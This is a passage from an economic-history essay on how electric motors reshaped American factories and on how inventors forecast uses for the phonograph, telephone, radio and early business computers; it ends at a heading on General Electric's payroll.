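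Most of these appliances did old jobs. People had long pressed clothes with irons heated on a stove, for example. The electric fan comes closer to a new use, since hardly any household would have kept an engine to move air around a bedroom. Seely's iron did not catch on at first because it lacked complements, such as house wiring and a power station that ran in the daytime.

Edison therefore foresaw the kinds of use that followed, and was wrong mainly about how cheap they would be and how soon they would come. He also guessed well about the gas companies, predicting in the notebook that competition from electricity would lead them to sell less gas for lighting and more for heating, and that their market would grow as a result.

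## Electric motors in factories built for steam

Edison wanted factories on his network because they would buy current in the daytime, when few customers needed lamps. An electric motor probably first powered factory machinery in 1883, the year after his Pearl Street station opened. Like Watt's rotative engine a century earlier, the motor drove the shafts that already turned the machines. Engineers were describing better arrangements by 1891, but most American manufacturers did not adopt the best of them until after the First World War.

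Nobody collected full statistics on how factories carried power to their machines. Devine pieced the story together from engineering journals and the meetings of technical societies, and found three stages:

1. Electric line-shaft drive, in which one large motor turned the old shafts.
2. Group drive, in which several smaller motors each turned a short shaft for a group of machines.
3. Unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor.

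### The line-shaft factory

In most steam-powered factories, one engine drove all the machines. It turned a line shaft, an iron or steel rod usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter countershafts, also on the ceiling, and from there down to the machines. To start a lathe, the operator pulled a lever that worked a clutch or slid the belt onto a driving pulley.

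Owners had to set machines in rows parallel to the shafts, even if parts then had to travel back and forth across the floor between operations. In multistorey buildings, belts passed through holes in the floors. Fire could spread through these holes, so owners often enclosed the belts in expensive towers. The belts also blocked light and kept greasy dust in the air. Workers spent much time tightening them and filling the oilers above each shaft hanger.

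All the shafting turned from morning until night, however few machines were in use. Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982), cites estimates from the period that turning the shafting took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. C. S. Hussey, a textile manufacturer, put the loss at one horsepower for every 100 feet of shafting. At that rate, a cotton mill with 5,000 feet of shafting used 50 horsepower just to turn it. A broken line shaft stopped every machine in the room, and a broken engine stopped the whole factory.

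### One motor on the old shafts

Small workshops had a good reason to replace their steam engines. An engine of 5 to 10 horsepower burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while one of 500 horsepower or more could burn as little as 1.5. In an 1891 lecture, the engineer Louis Bell calculated that a workshop could buy five horsepower of electricity for the daily wages of the man who tended a small engine and its boiler.

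Printers were among the first to switch to electric motors, because motors ran at a steady speed and were easy to control. The Boston Bank Note and Lithograph Company drove all its presses, folders and cutters from one 10-horsepower motor belted to a line shaft. The motor took up less than 18 cubic feet, while a steam engine for the same work would have needed 10 to 15 times the space.

Electricity drew large mills because it gave them cheap power generated elsewhere. The Ponemah textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, brought in current from a dam upriver and put its motors in the basement, near the steam engines they replaced. One motor drove 1,200 looms. The owners kept the shafts and belts, so the mill kept its old layout, stayed dark, and still faced the risk of fire and of one fault stopping a thousand machines.

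This use was strictly imitative, since the motor replaced the steam engine and did the same job. Devine adds that manufacturers at the time did not see it as a half-measure. They already had the shafts and were used to working with them, and a motor improved the system while changing only its power source. By 1918 few factories still worked this way, though a Maine shoe factory did until 1962.

### Group drive

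The General Electric works at Schenectady, New York, was probably the first large plant to use group drive. In the early 1890s it had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet per motor, in perhaps 40 shops spread over nearly twelve acres.

Each shop could now start and stop by itself, which saved a lot of power. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, estimated that even the busiest tools stood idle for a quarter of working hours, and some large ones for three-quarters. The Morris Safe Company in Massachusetts, which opened a plant with group drive in 1895, estimated that it burned 20 to 25 per cent less coal than its old belt-driven shop with about the same number of tools. It could not save much more because the short shafts wasted power too. In one test of the period, with a motor driving seven lathes and a grindstone, turning the shafts took 56 to 88 per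 cent of the power.

Group drive also gave architects more freedom. A motor could drive a shaft running in any direction, so in 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a Connecticut factory with six wings at right angles to the main building. Belts could hardly have carried power around so many corners. Owners could put the machines for related operations together in one department, and move the steam plant to the basement or another building. They no longer had to cut belt holes in the floors, and many paid lower fire insurance premiums as a result. When a shaft broke, only one shop had to stop instead of the whole factory.

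However, shafts and belts still hung over most machines. They blocked light and kept out overhead cranes almost everywhere except on floors where workers assembled very large products.

### A motor on every machine

Unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, did away with the shafts. The United States Government Printing Office was using it by 1899, and its staff measured the energy saved. With thirteen presses running, group drive used 0.553 watt-hours per impression and separate motors used 0.485, or 12 per cent less. With only five running, group drive used more than 0.83, while separate motors still used 0.485.

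The chief electrician, W. H. Tapley, valued the 15 per cent rise in output at $45,000 and thought the saving in power insignificant by comparison. The office also fitted forty more presses into the same building, because it could now use floor space that the shafts had made awkward.

The gains came from several changes that owners could make once the shafts had gone:

- They could place machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved forward through the plant without doubling back. They could also move a machine without stopping its neighbours.
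- Cranes could reach any part of the floor. Lifting heavy pieces in and out of a machine had often taken longer than the cutting.
- Roofs no longer had to hold up tons of shafting, so buildings could be lighter and were more often of one storey. Some had skylights, and lamps could hang where the belts had been.
- Belts slipped under load, which slowed the machines unevenly. A motor kept a steadier speed, and operators could change it without leaving their work.
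- A fault in one motor stopped one machine.
- A growing firm could add a department by running wires to it, and keep producing in the meantime.

Electric motors still did the steam engine's job of turning machines. The portable power tool came closest to a new use, because a worker could carry it around a half-built locomotive, which was impossible with a tool driven by a line shaft. Otherwise the gains came from redesigning factories, which made the same kinds of goods as before.

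### Why cheaper power mattered so little

Manufacturers first bought motors to save on power, though Devine found that fuel or purchased electricity usually made up only 0.5 to 3 per cent of a product's total cost.

Suppose a factory spends $100 making a batch of goods, of which $3 goes on energy. Group drive typically saved 20 to 25 per cent of the coal, so the batch would cost 75 cents less at best, and even free power would save only $3. In a factory that spent only 50 cents on energy, group drive would save about 12 cents at best.

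In 1901 Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

Suppose that materials and energy make up half of the $100, and wages, buildings and machinery the other half. If the factory makes a quarter more goods with the same workers and plant, that second $50 is spread over 1.25 batches, or $40 a batch. The total cost of a batch falls from $100 to $90, a saving about thirteen times as large as the largest possible saving on fuel.

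The reported gains are probably higher than an average factory would have seen. Firms that had chosen electricity reported them at meetings of engineers who favoured it, and firms often reorganised the work when they fitted motors. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure, because in this example a 2 per cent rise in output would have been worth more than the best saving on fuel.

### Engineers who saw it coming

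The mechanical engineer H. C. Spaulding described both group drive and unit drive in an 1891 paper. He complained that manufacturers thought of electricity as a way to bring power to the factory, not to distribute it inside. He urged them to arrange machines in groups, each with its own motor. He also wrote that it was already possible to equip a complete printing house "without using a hanger, line shaft, or belt", with power coming through hidden wires. Eight years later, the Government Printing Office was running its presses this way.

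In 1893 a textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, asked for bids to bring power across a canal from the river. Westinghouse and Siemens-Halske both proposed large motors to turn the mill's line shafts. S. B. Paine, a salesman for General Electric, proposed seventeen 65-horsepower motors on the ceiling, each driving a group of machines. They would take up no floor space and stir up less dirt, and because they ran on alternating current, they would not throw sparks into the lint-filled air. The mill accepted Paine's bid, although it was the most expensive.

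From 1895 Crocker led discussions at the American Institute of Electrical Engineers and elsewhere, in which engineers worked out most of the remaining advantages. One speaker in 1895 predicted that small electric cranes would transform the handling of materials once the ceilings were clear. By 1904 engineers were calling such cranes an "inestimable boon". Another member, Oberlin Smith, thought it hardly mattered whether motors used 5 or 20 per cent more or less power, given their other benefits to a shop.

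Few buyers of motors seem to have expected this. An engineer at the Crocker-Wheeler Electric Company recalled that many factories had switched because his firm promised to cut their coal bills by 20 to 60 per cent, and then "found that they were making other savings than those that had been promised". Specialists had begun to write about the largest benefit several years earlier.

Specialists also disagreed about whether every tool should have its own motor. C. E. Emery, who took part in the same discussions, called the idea an "extreme view", and most engineers of the 1890s agreed with him. By 1904 most engineers expected nearly all large tools to have their own motors, an arrangement called unit drive. One enthusiast, G. S. Dunn, said that even very small machines would have it "soon". They did, but not until the 1920s. As late as 1926 F. H. Penney of General Electric wrote that it was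 hard to choose between group and unit drive without knowing all of a factory's conditions.

### Why it took thirty years

David and Wright attribute most of the delay to old factories that still worked. The cost example shows why their owners might have been right to wait. Suppose that $15 of the original $100 cost per batch covers a building and machinery that the owner has already bought and could not sell. Staying in the old factory then requires only $85 in new spending per batch. A new electric factory costs $90 per batch, including its building and machines, so the owner saves $5 by staying. A newcomer, who has to build a factory either way, would choose the electric one at $90 over the old kind at $100. Similarly, power companies found it easier to sell motors to firms that were building new plants than to firms that already generated their own electricity.

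Motors for unit drive were also expensive. The machines in a group rarely all needed full power at once, so a single motor could be sized for their average load. With unit drive, each motor had to handle its own machine at full load, and the total motor capacity was often five to seven times as large. Lighter buildings and the absence of shafting sometimes offset this expense, but unit drive usually cost somewhat more to install.

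Toolmakers were slow to adapt their machines to electric motors. In 1901 they still built most of them to run from a belt, and bolting a motor to such a machine sometimes improved its performance only slightly. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 per cent of their range. That year the engineer F. B. Duncan called for "a complete re-design" of machine tools around the motor. A 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend.

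Nikola Tesla invented the alternating-current induction motor in 1888, and Westinghouse began selling it four years later. It was lighter, simpler and cheaper than a direct-current motor, but its speed was hard to vary. This drawback mattered less as factories bought specialised machines that did one job at nearly one speed. Devine could not tell whether the motors encouraged specialisation or specialisation encouraged the use of the motors.

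Finally, cheap electricity from utilities came late. In 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 64 per cent of their motor capacity. Small firms that could not afford a generating plant often rented shaft power with their floor space. Steam turbines and longer transmission lines then made large power stations much cheaper to run, and utilities merged into regional networks regulated by states instead of towns. Their prices fell substantially in real terms from about 1914 to 1917. By 1919 factories bought the electricity for 57 per cent of their motor capacity.

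Some utilities also offered advice. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to do the engineering and installation for free. Its head of sales, Sarah Sheridan, had engineers promote higher output to customers as part of the service.

### The surge of the 1920s

In *Computer and Dynamo*, David suggested that an observer in 1900 might have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the economic statistics". The phrase adapts the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark about computers. *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a short 1990 article, spread the comparison widely, and David set out the reasoning again in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000).

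A technology that only a twentieth of factories use well can do little for average national productivity, however good it is. Adoption and improvement can also hold each other back for decades, because buyers wait for better and cheaper equipment while makers improve it as sales grow. Electric motors supplied about 5 per cent of the power capacity driving American factory machinery in 1899 and 11 per cent in 1904, and they passed half only around 1920.

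The table combines the power and productivity figures in Devine's report. Both productivity columns are indexes that stand at 100 in 1879.

| Year | Electric share of drive capacity | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 126.8 | 77.5 |
| 1899 | 4.8% | 146.2 | 69.9 |
| 1909 | 24.7% | 166.5 | 59.4 |
| 1919 | 53.1% | 186.6 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | 78.4% | 321.5 | 74.5 |

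Between 1909 and 1919 the electric share of factory power more than doubled, yet output per hour rose by only 12 per cent and output per unit of capital fell. In the next decade output per hour rose by 72 per cent, and output per unit of capital by about half. Replacing steam with electricity therefore cannot alone explain the surge. Its timing fits the spread of unit drive much better, and David found a strong association between the two.

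Nobody had counted unit drives, so David used the spread of "secondary motors" as a proxy. In Devine's tables, that term covers every motor running on electricity that the factory generated itself, even one that turned a shaft for fifty machines. If David's series uses the same definition, it measures unit drive only roughly.

David later qualified the argument. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), he and the economic historian Gavin Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major manufacturing groups after 1919. The speed-up was so widespread that it must have had causes common to most industries, and they concluded that electrification was one and the labour market another.

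Before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year emigrated to the United States. The war stopped most of this immigration, and Congress then closed it off with new laws in the early 1920s. After 1920, an hour of industrial labour cost 50 to 70 per cent more, relative to other prices, than it had a decade before. Employers chose new workers more carefully and kept them longer. Steadier workers suited an electrified factory, where one careless person could interrupt the flow of materials for everyone. Firms were investing heavily in new plants at the same time, so many could start with a fresh layout.

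David and Wright found that industries with larger gains in output per worker also tended to have larger gains in output per unit of capital. Higher wages alone would not explain this, because if firms had only been replacing expensive workers with machines, output per unit of capital would have fallen as output per worker rose. Output per unit of capital also rose more in industries that had electrified further. These are correlations between industries, so they cannot show how much of the surge each cause produced.

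### Electrification in other countries

Britain gives some check on the American story. British manufacturing electrified later, because Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board, which built the national grid, only in 1926. By the end of the 1930s British factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 1.9 per cent a year from 1924 to 1937, up from 0.6 per cent before the war, a clear improvement but far smaller than the American jump to more than 5 per cent.

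David and Wright suggest that American firms had long experience of high wages, and that American high schools were producing workers who could easily learn new routines on the job. They do not claim to have separated these influences from the many other differences between the United States and Britain, such as Britain's loss of export markets in the 1920s.

The econometric study *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* compares the use of electricity in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and finds no general productivity bonus of the kind that many models of general-purpose technologies predict. Gains from electric power differed widely between countries and between industries. This counts against any theory in which a motor raises productivity wherever it is installed. It is weaker evidence against David and Wright's account,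 since they expected the gain to depend on what else was happening, although the American gains of the 1920s were spread more evenly than the paper's overall finding would suggest.

The comparison with computers is also imperfect. Jovanovic and Rousseau found in *General Purpose Technologies* (2005) that American industry adopted electricity more broadly than information technology, and that productivity slowed less in the electrical era.

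Japan had less steam machinery to replace. By 1930 its factories had moved to electric power more completely than American ones, according to research by the economist Ryoshin Minami that David and Wright summarise. Many small weaving workshops had never had an engine and went straight from hand looms to power looms with small electric motors, which gave them much the same rate of return as the large mills. The big cotton-spinning mills, which did have machinery to convert, mostly stayed with group drive until the mid-1920s, as American factories had.

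## The phonograph, the telephone and radio: what their makers expected

The phonograph, the telephone and radio are narrower technologies than steam or electricity. They do little more than store or carry sound and messages, and none gave manufacturers a reason to rebuild their factories. They belong here because the people who made and sold them wrote down what they expected, in one case as a numbered list, so we can check the forecasts against what happened.

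### Edison's ten uses for the phonograph

Edison built the first phonograph in 1877. A speaker's voice shook a thin plate, and a point attached to the plate pressed dents into tinfoil on a turning cylinder. When the point ran over the dents again, the plate shook in the same way and reproduced the voice. In *The Perfected Phonograph* (1888), Edison recalled finding the effect almost by accident. He was working on a machine to repeat telegraph messages, and when it ran fast it hummed like indistinct talk.

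He set out the uses in an 1878 magazine article, the North American Review's *The Phonograph and its Future*, under headings and without numbers. The list of ten that people usually quote comes from the 1888 article, where Edison summarised his own predictions. It leaves out advertising and the recorded speeches of statesmen, which he had also named the first time. These are the ten, with what became of each:

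1. Letters and dictation without a stenographer. Offices bought dictation machines from the late 1880s and kept using them for most of the next century. Recorded letters sent through the post never caught on.
2. Books for the blind. These arrived in the 1930s, on slow-turning discs that held far more speech than a cylinder.
3. Teaching elocution. Phonographs did some of this, mostly for foreign languages. The National Phonograph Company's *The Phonograph and How to Use It* (1900), a manual for owners, has a chapter on language study.
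4. Music. This became the main business from the 1890s, first on coin-operated cylinder machines and later on discs.
5. The family record, including the last words of the dying. Owners of cylinder machines did record one another, and the 1900 manual has a piece on giving a phonograph party. Home recording became easy only with tape recorders, after the Second World War.
6. Music boxes and toys. Edison's factory made talking dolls in 1890, which worked badly and sold poorly, as Stephens (2023), in *From Talking Machines to Music Machines*, recounts. Toy makers succeeded around 1960 with dolls that had a tiny record inside.
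7. Clocks that speak the time. From the 1930s people in some cities could telephone to hear a recorded voice give the time.
8. Preserving languages. Around 1900 anthropologists made thousands of cylinder recordings. Stephens reports that some communities now use them to revive endangered languages.
9. Recorded lessons. Schools took these up on a large scale only with tape, in the language laboratories of the 1950s and 1960s.
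10. Recording telephone messages. Answering machines did part of this job, and became common in homes in the 1980s, also with tape.

Edison's list of uses was very good, since every item came true in some form. But tape did more than the phonograph for family recordings, lessons and telephone messages. Recorded books had to wait because early recordings were too short. In 1878 Edison expected a ten-inch sheet of foil to hold about 40,000 words, but the standard wax cylinder of 1888 held 800 to 1,000, so a book of that length would have filled at least forty cylinders.

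### Dictation first, music fourth

Edison was much worse at judging which use would matter most. In 1878 he wrote that the phonograph's "main utility" was letter-writing and other dictation, and he designed the machine for that purpose. That February, in a letter printed in American Heritage (1986), he had offered to demonstrate it to General Benjamin Butler and promised one of the general's stenographers a chance to take down 500 clearly spoken words in a minute.

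Edison expected the phonograph to do more than take dictation. A businessman would speak a letter and post the foil recording in an envelope, and the recipient would listen while busy with something else. Neither would need a clerk. Edison mentioned having a clerk write out the recording only as a stopgap for the early days, when a correspondent in Hong Kong might not yet own a phonograph.

Typing up recorded letters was meant as a stopgap, but it became the main business. A spoken letter was useless unless both people had machines, while an office with one machine could send a typed letter to anybody. Edison saw this problem by 1888 and proposed pay stations where people could hear their recorded letters.

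His rivals ranked the uses the same way. From 1881 Alexander Graham Bell, the inventor of the telephone, paid for work on a better phonograph. In 1887 his team began selling the graphophone, which recorded on wax, according to Recording History's *Building the American Dictating Machine Industry*. Charles Tainter, one of the graphophone's designers, wrote in 1888 that both houses of Congress were using the machines to help report their proceedings, as Office Museum's *Dictating Machines* notes. Dictation was a reasonable bet because businesses already paid stenographers, so a seller could work out what a machine might save.

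The North American Phonograph Company leased both kinds of machine through 33 local companies. Their number soon fell to 19, and none of these made a profit from business machines, according to CAPS News' *The Development Of Cylinder Records*. Stenographers opposed the machines, which were also expensive, complicated and unreliable.

In November 1889 Louis Glass, who ran the local company in San Francisco, put a coin-operated phonograph in the Palais Royale Saloon. Marsden (2015), in *The first jukebox*, describes a box with a single wax cylinder inside, so customers could not choose a song, and they listened through stethoscope-style tubes. The machine was a local sensation. By 1891 as many as a third of all the cylinder machines in operation were purely for entertainment.

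Edison spoke out against the trend, according to Sound Beat's *Phonograph History*, but the local companies went along with it because it made money. UCSB Library reports that the success of musical recordings soon changed his mind.

Yet Edison had described the record business fairly accurately in 1888. He imagined a person alone in a room ordering "an assorted supply of wax cylinders" with songs, piano music, stories and even whole operas on them. He introduced this with "I may add", after going through his ten earlier predictions, and gave much more space to offices. Stephens writes that neither Edison nor Bell foresaw how their inventions would revolutionise the music business. That is fair about the scale of the change, but Edison did foresee that people would order recorded music to play for themselves.

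The gramophone, which eventually dominated the market, could not do most of what Edison had ranked highest. Emile Berliner patented it in 1887. It played flat discs, which a factory could stamp in large numbers from one master, but its owner could not record on it. Buyers therefore gave up dictation, spoken letters and recordings of family voices, and got cheaper and longer recordings of professional musicians. Berliner's partner Eldridge Johnson turned the American business into the Victor company in 1901 and signed opera stars such as Enrico Caruso. Stephens considers the change from talking machine to music machine complete by the First World War.

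Dictation survived as a smaller trade, but it still employed the clerks Edison had expected to do away with. According to the caption of a 1908 photograph, about 200 stenographers at the mail-order firm Sears typed some 10,000 letters a day from graphophone recordings, or about 50 each.

The phonograph also poorly fits the usual story that new technologies first imitate old uses. It first drew the public through exhibitions. At one in St. Louis in June 1878, it played back a cornet solo and a man reciting nursery rhymes, which nothing older could have done. The imitative use, taking over part of a stenographer's job, came nine years later.

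### The telephone as a better telegraph

In the same 1878 article, Edison forecast the future of the telephone. He thought it was limited to "simple conversational chit-chat" and minor business because it left no record. He expected that adding a phonograph to the line would fix this, and that people would then choose to do important business by telephone even when they could meet. He was wrong to treat chat as a flaw, but he was right about the exchange, which he expected would soon let a subscriber in New York request three minutes with a subscriber in Boston.

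People in the telephone industry made the same mistake for much longer. The sociologist Claude Fischer (1990) studied American telephone advertising and concluded that promoters saw the telephone as a descendant of the telegraph and assumed people would use it the same way. Telegrams were short because senders paid by the word, and mostly concerned business or emergencies. According to Engines of Our Ingenuity, a radio series on the history of technology, advertisers therefore recommended the telephone for passing on news, ordering groceries and sending urgent messages.

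A better-known story is that the telegraph company Western Union refused to buy Bell's patents in the 1870s, at a price usually given as $100,000. ROTEL's *From Dots and Dashes to Dial Tones*, a textbook chapter, treats the refusal as a mistake that the company soon recognised. The evidence for the story is thin. Its usual source is Bell's assistant Thomas Watson, who published it more than thirty years later, and a much-quoted company memo dismissing the telephone as a toy seems to be a later invention. *Telephomania* (2014), a working paper on the early industry, describes a tradition of triumphalist history written from the viewpoint of the managers of AT&T, the company that grew out of Bell's, and a story about a rival's mistake fits that tradition.

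Even if the story is true, it is poor evidence that Western Union failed to see how the telephone could be used. The company could have doubted the patents or objected to the price. It soon hired Edison to improve the telephone and entered the business itself. Bell's company sued in 1878, and Western Union eventually withdrew in return for 20 per cent of Bell's telephone rental income over the remaining life of the patents.

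### Fifty years of discouraging conversation

The evidence about social calls is much better. Fischer told WNYC Studios' *Smooth Operator* that for about half a century telephone companies printed notices in their directories telling customers to be quick and businesslike, but customers chatted anyway. Smithsonian Magazine's *Texting Isn't the First New Technology Thought to Impair Social Skills* reports that in 1909 a disapproving company manager surveyed calls and classed 30 per cent of them as "idle gossip", with an average length of seven and a half minutes.

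AT&T's head of publicity, Arthur Page, mocked the rule in a speech to the company's commercial managers in June 1928. In *Public Relations and Sales* (1928), he compared the industry's view of "frivolous conversation" to car makers asking their customers to drive only when they had something important to do. Car makers had spent about $120 million on advertising in 1927, against about $3.5 million for the telephone industry. Page also complained that an article for a company magazine had boasted of how little American families spent on telephones.

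Fischer gives two reasons for the change. AT&T's managers saw cars spreading much faster than telephones in the 1920s, largely because people enjoyed them. People from marketing and journalism, including Page, also replaced the older managers, who had come from the telegraph business.

Early telephone managers may have understood that people liked to talk, and discouraged it because it cost the companies money. Many subscribers paid a flat rate for local service, so a long chat brought in no extra revenue and tied up lines and operators that other callers wanted. Page told his audience that there was less profit in expanding the local exchange business than in other industries. Flat rates can't explain everything, though, since companies could have changed their prices to make conversation profitable, and few seem to have thought it worth the trouble.

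Fischer's account, which credits consumers alone with making the telephone sociable, holds for the first decades, but AT&T also encouraged social use after Page's generation took over.

### Newspapers and operas by telephone

Some people expected the telephone to carry performances to listeners, as radio later did. Bell played music over it in his demonstrations, including one for Queen Victoria. *Electrophone System*, a history of the British services, describes companies that carried performances by telephone from theatres and churches to private homes.

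The most successful service of this kind was Telefon Hírmondó, which Tivadar Puskás founded in Budapest in 1893. Denison visited expecting a fad and, in *The Telephone Newspaper* (1901), described a business with 6,200 subscribers and about 180 staff. Readers with strong voices, called stentors, took ten-minute turns reading news, stock prices and parliamentary reports into the mouthpiece. They read from 10:30 a.m. to 10:30 p.m., following a timetable that hung beside each receiver. The service also carried concerts in the late afternoon and had wires running from the Opera House.

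By Denison's figures, subscribers paid 18 florins a year, which comes to 111,600 florins in total, or 9,300 a month. The service cost between 9,000 and 10,000 florins a month to run, so subscriptions only about covered the costs. Any profit had to come from advertisers, who paid one florin for twelve seconds between items of news.

The American novelist Edward Bellamy had imagined a similar service, as Pearson's Magazine (1901) reminded its readers, and Denison expected to see one in the United States soon. Promoters there later chartered at least a dozen companies on the Budapest model, but only two opened, one of them in Newark, New Jersey. *Telephone Newspaper* (Colton, 1912) reports that in October 1911 the Newark subscribers heard baseball news from New York's Polo Grounds at home while crowds waited for it at newspaper bulletin boards. The service suspended operations the next February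 for lack of money, and a revival that summer also failed, according to *Broadcasting in 1912* (Rowe, 1925).

Wire was a large part of the difficulty. When Denison visited, the Budapest company had 560 kilometres of it, about 90 metres per subscriber. Denison also thought the sound was good enough for news but not for music. Telefon Hírmondó outlasted its imitators, and from December 1925 it mainly relayed Hungarian radio.

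### Radio and the problem of eavesdroppers

Guglielmo Marconi sold radio from the late 1890s as a telegraph without wires. Its best customers were ships, which no wire could reach. A telegraph line carried a message to one office, but a wireless signal reached everyone in range who had a receiver, and people who paid to send private messages did not want others to hear them. In 1900 Marconi patented a way of tuning a transmitter and receiver to each other, so that stations could work without interfering and outsiders would find it harder to listen. In 1903 the magician Nevil Maskelyne sent insults in Morse code to the receiver at a public demonstration in London. Broadcasting later made use of the fact that anyone with a receiver could listen, which had been a defect for private messages. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg used broadcasting to illustrate how uncertain the uses of a new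 technology are.

Amateurs and inventors broadcast by radio before the large companies did. Lee de Forest, who invented the first amplifying vacuum tube, transmitted a live performance of *Tosca* from the Metropolitan Opera and a speech in favour of votes for women. In the autumn of 1916 he began daily broadcasts from Highbridge in New York. His listeners were mostly amateurs, along with operators on ships in the harbour.

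David Sarnoff, a young manager at Marconi's American company in the same city, proposed a "Radio Music Box" that would make radio a household utility like the piano or phonograph. United States Early Radio History, a website that reprints the proposal, considers de Forest's station the likely inspiration. Sarnoff wrote that others had tried to bring music into homes by wire and failed because wires were poorly suited to it. A single transmitter could reach hundreds of thousands of families at once.

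The date of this proposal matters for judging his foresight, and historians dispute it. Sarnoff placed it in 1915, and Hagley's *Who Was David Sarnoff?*, a museum's account, still does. Haskins, in *Radio Music Box Memo*, reviews the documents that the historian Louise Benjamin found:

- On 8 November 1916 Sarnoff sent his superior, Edward Nally, a few lines about "my 'music box scheme'", which they had discussed before.
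- Nally replied the next day that the company should "at once take steps to protect our interests".
- In 1925 a researcher looked through company files for Sarnoff and found nothing on the subject from before 1916.
- The detailed text that everyone quotes survives in a report of 31 January 1920.

Nally's reply contradicts the popular version, found in PBS's *About Sarnoff*, in which he quickly rejected the idea. Haskins thinks Sarnoff probably had the idea by 1916 and worked out the details by 1920, then described the 1920 text as if he had written it in 1916. Even January 1920 was ten months before Westinghouse's station KDKA in Pittsburgh began regular broadcasts. In either year, though, Sarnoff was predicting a business for something de Forest had already shown to work.

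Sarnoff's forecast was unusually specific:

| What Sarnoff proposed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Music, lectures, news and baseball scores at home | Early stations offered all of these |
| A set at about $75 | RCA's first home set cost $75, without its tube, batteries, aerial or headphones |
| A loudspeaker instead of headphones | Early buyers mostly listened through headphones |
| Perhaps a million sets, to 7 per cent of families | About 40 per cent of American households had a radio by 1930 |
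| Sales of about $75 million | RCA sold $83.5 million worth in its first three years |
| Sales of sets and publicity for the company pay for programmes | Advertising paid for them |

The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) took over American Marconi in 1919 and kept Sarnoff. The sales figure and the details of the first set come from The College of New Jersey's *Item of the Week*, which calls his estimates "wildly low". His estimate of the number of homes was indeed wildly low, partly because many other firms sold radios too. But his sales figure was close to what RCA took in over three years, and he had set no deadline.

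His biggest mistake was about who would pay for broadcasting. RCA later set up a committee to find a way of funding broadcasts without advertising, and the committee reported that there wasn't one. Twenty years earlier, Telefon Hírmondó had already been selling advertisements by the second.

AT&T came to radio advertising by copying the telephone. In 1922 it opened station WEAF in New York and treated it rather like a public call box, where anyone could pay to talk to the whole city. Few private citizens wanted to, but that August a property company bought time to promote its apartments, and other firms followed. In 1926 AT&T agreed to give up owning stations and kept the profitable business of connecting them by wire.

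Early radio stations mostly broadcast old kinds of entertainment, playing phonograph records and relaying concerts, sermons and sport. The difference was that a very large number of people could now hear the same thing at once, without paying for a wire or a ticket. American Memory, a Library of Congress collection, attributes the decline of Edison's record business to radio. The business stopped making records in October 1929.

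### Naming a use and ranking it

People had identified the uses that made these inventions famous well before those uses became large businesses. Edison listed recorded music as a use for the phonograph in 1878. Telephone companies knew about social calls from the start, since they repeatedly discouraged customers from making them. Budapest had a broadcasting service that did not use radio in 1893. The makers erred mainly in judging which uses would be most important. They gave priority to uses that resembled services people already paid for, which were stenography for the phonograph, telegrams for the telephone, and messages to ships for radio.

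Edison named about a dozen uses for the phonograph, but his list was less useful than it seems because it didn't rank them reliably. Long lists are easy to get right, particularly when the forecaster sets no dates. An investor who read the 1878 article would have learned that music was possible and that office dictation was the use to invest in. Most of those who leased dictation machines around 1890 lost money.

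Makers ranked the likely uses better once they had customers to watch. Glass's coin machine showed within months that people would pay to hear a song, and de Forest's amateurs showed Sarnoff that radio had an audience. But managers did not always act on what customers did. The telephone survey found a great deal of gossip in 1909, yet in 1928 Page was still trying to persuade AT&T's managers that gossip was good for business.

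## Business computers that took over punched-card work

The first electronic computers took over arithmetic that people had been doing by hand. During the Second World War, the US Army had mathematicians working out the paths of artillery shells with desk calculators, and it paid for a machine called ENIAC to do the sums faster. ENIAC was at least a hundred times as fast as the electromechanical machines before it, according to *US vs IBM Exhibit 14971* (Mancke, Fisher and McKie, 1980). Scientists could now attempt calculations that had been impractical, and some used ENIAC to test models for short-range weather forecasts.

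In the early 1950s most of the money in computing came from the military. IBM, then the leading maker of punched-card machines, says that 80 per cent of its computing revenue between 1952 and 1955 came from SAGE, an air-defence system. Noble, in *IBM Research Center*, puts the US Air Force's share of the company's electronic data processing revenue at over half for the 1950s. The lower figure makes sense if most business customers arrived in the second half of the decade. SAGE used computers to track aircraft from radar reports, which wartime crews had done by moving counters on a map.

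Around 1950, few people expected computers to find many buyers. According to Mancke and his co-authors, the only customers that seemed to need one were the armed forces, the Weather Bureau, intelligence agencies, defence contractors, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Census Bureau. The three economists wrote this as testimony in an antitrust case, with help from IBM's lawyers, and a doubtful market made IBM's investment look bolder. But IBM's own planners also seem to have expected few buyers. According to the website History of Computer Communications, they thought they could find customers for about thirty of the computers they called Defense Calculators. By 1958 American organisations had installed several thousand computers, and offices were becoming the main users.

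### How a punched-card office worked

Large offices already had machines for routine clerical work. Each record, such as one employee's pay, was a card with holes in it. Haigh (2001), in *The Chromium-Plated Tabulator*, describes what it took to print something as simple as a list of salaries by department:

1. A keypunch operator typed the information onto cards, and often someone typed it again on a second machine to catch mistakes.
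2. An operator ran the cards through a collator and a sorter to put them in order, by department and then by type of job.
3. The operator carried the stack to a tabulator, which read the cards one by one and printed a total whenever the department changed.

Someone had to wire a control board in each punched-card machine for each new task. In 1951, the Prudential insurance company spent more than $1.6 million on salaries for 600 tabulating staff, not counting keypunch operators.

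With a computer, one program could do many of these steps without anyone carrying cards between machines. Richard Sprague, who sold computers, told a meeting of punched-card supervisors in 1953 that the computer could replace everyone in their departments, including the head.

### General Electric's payroll

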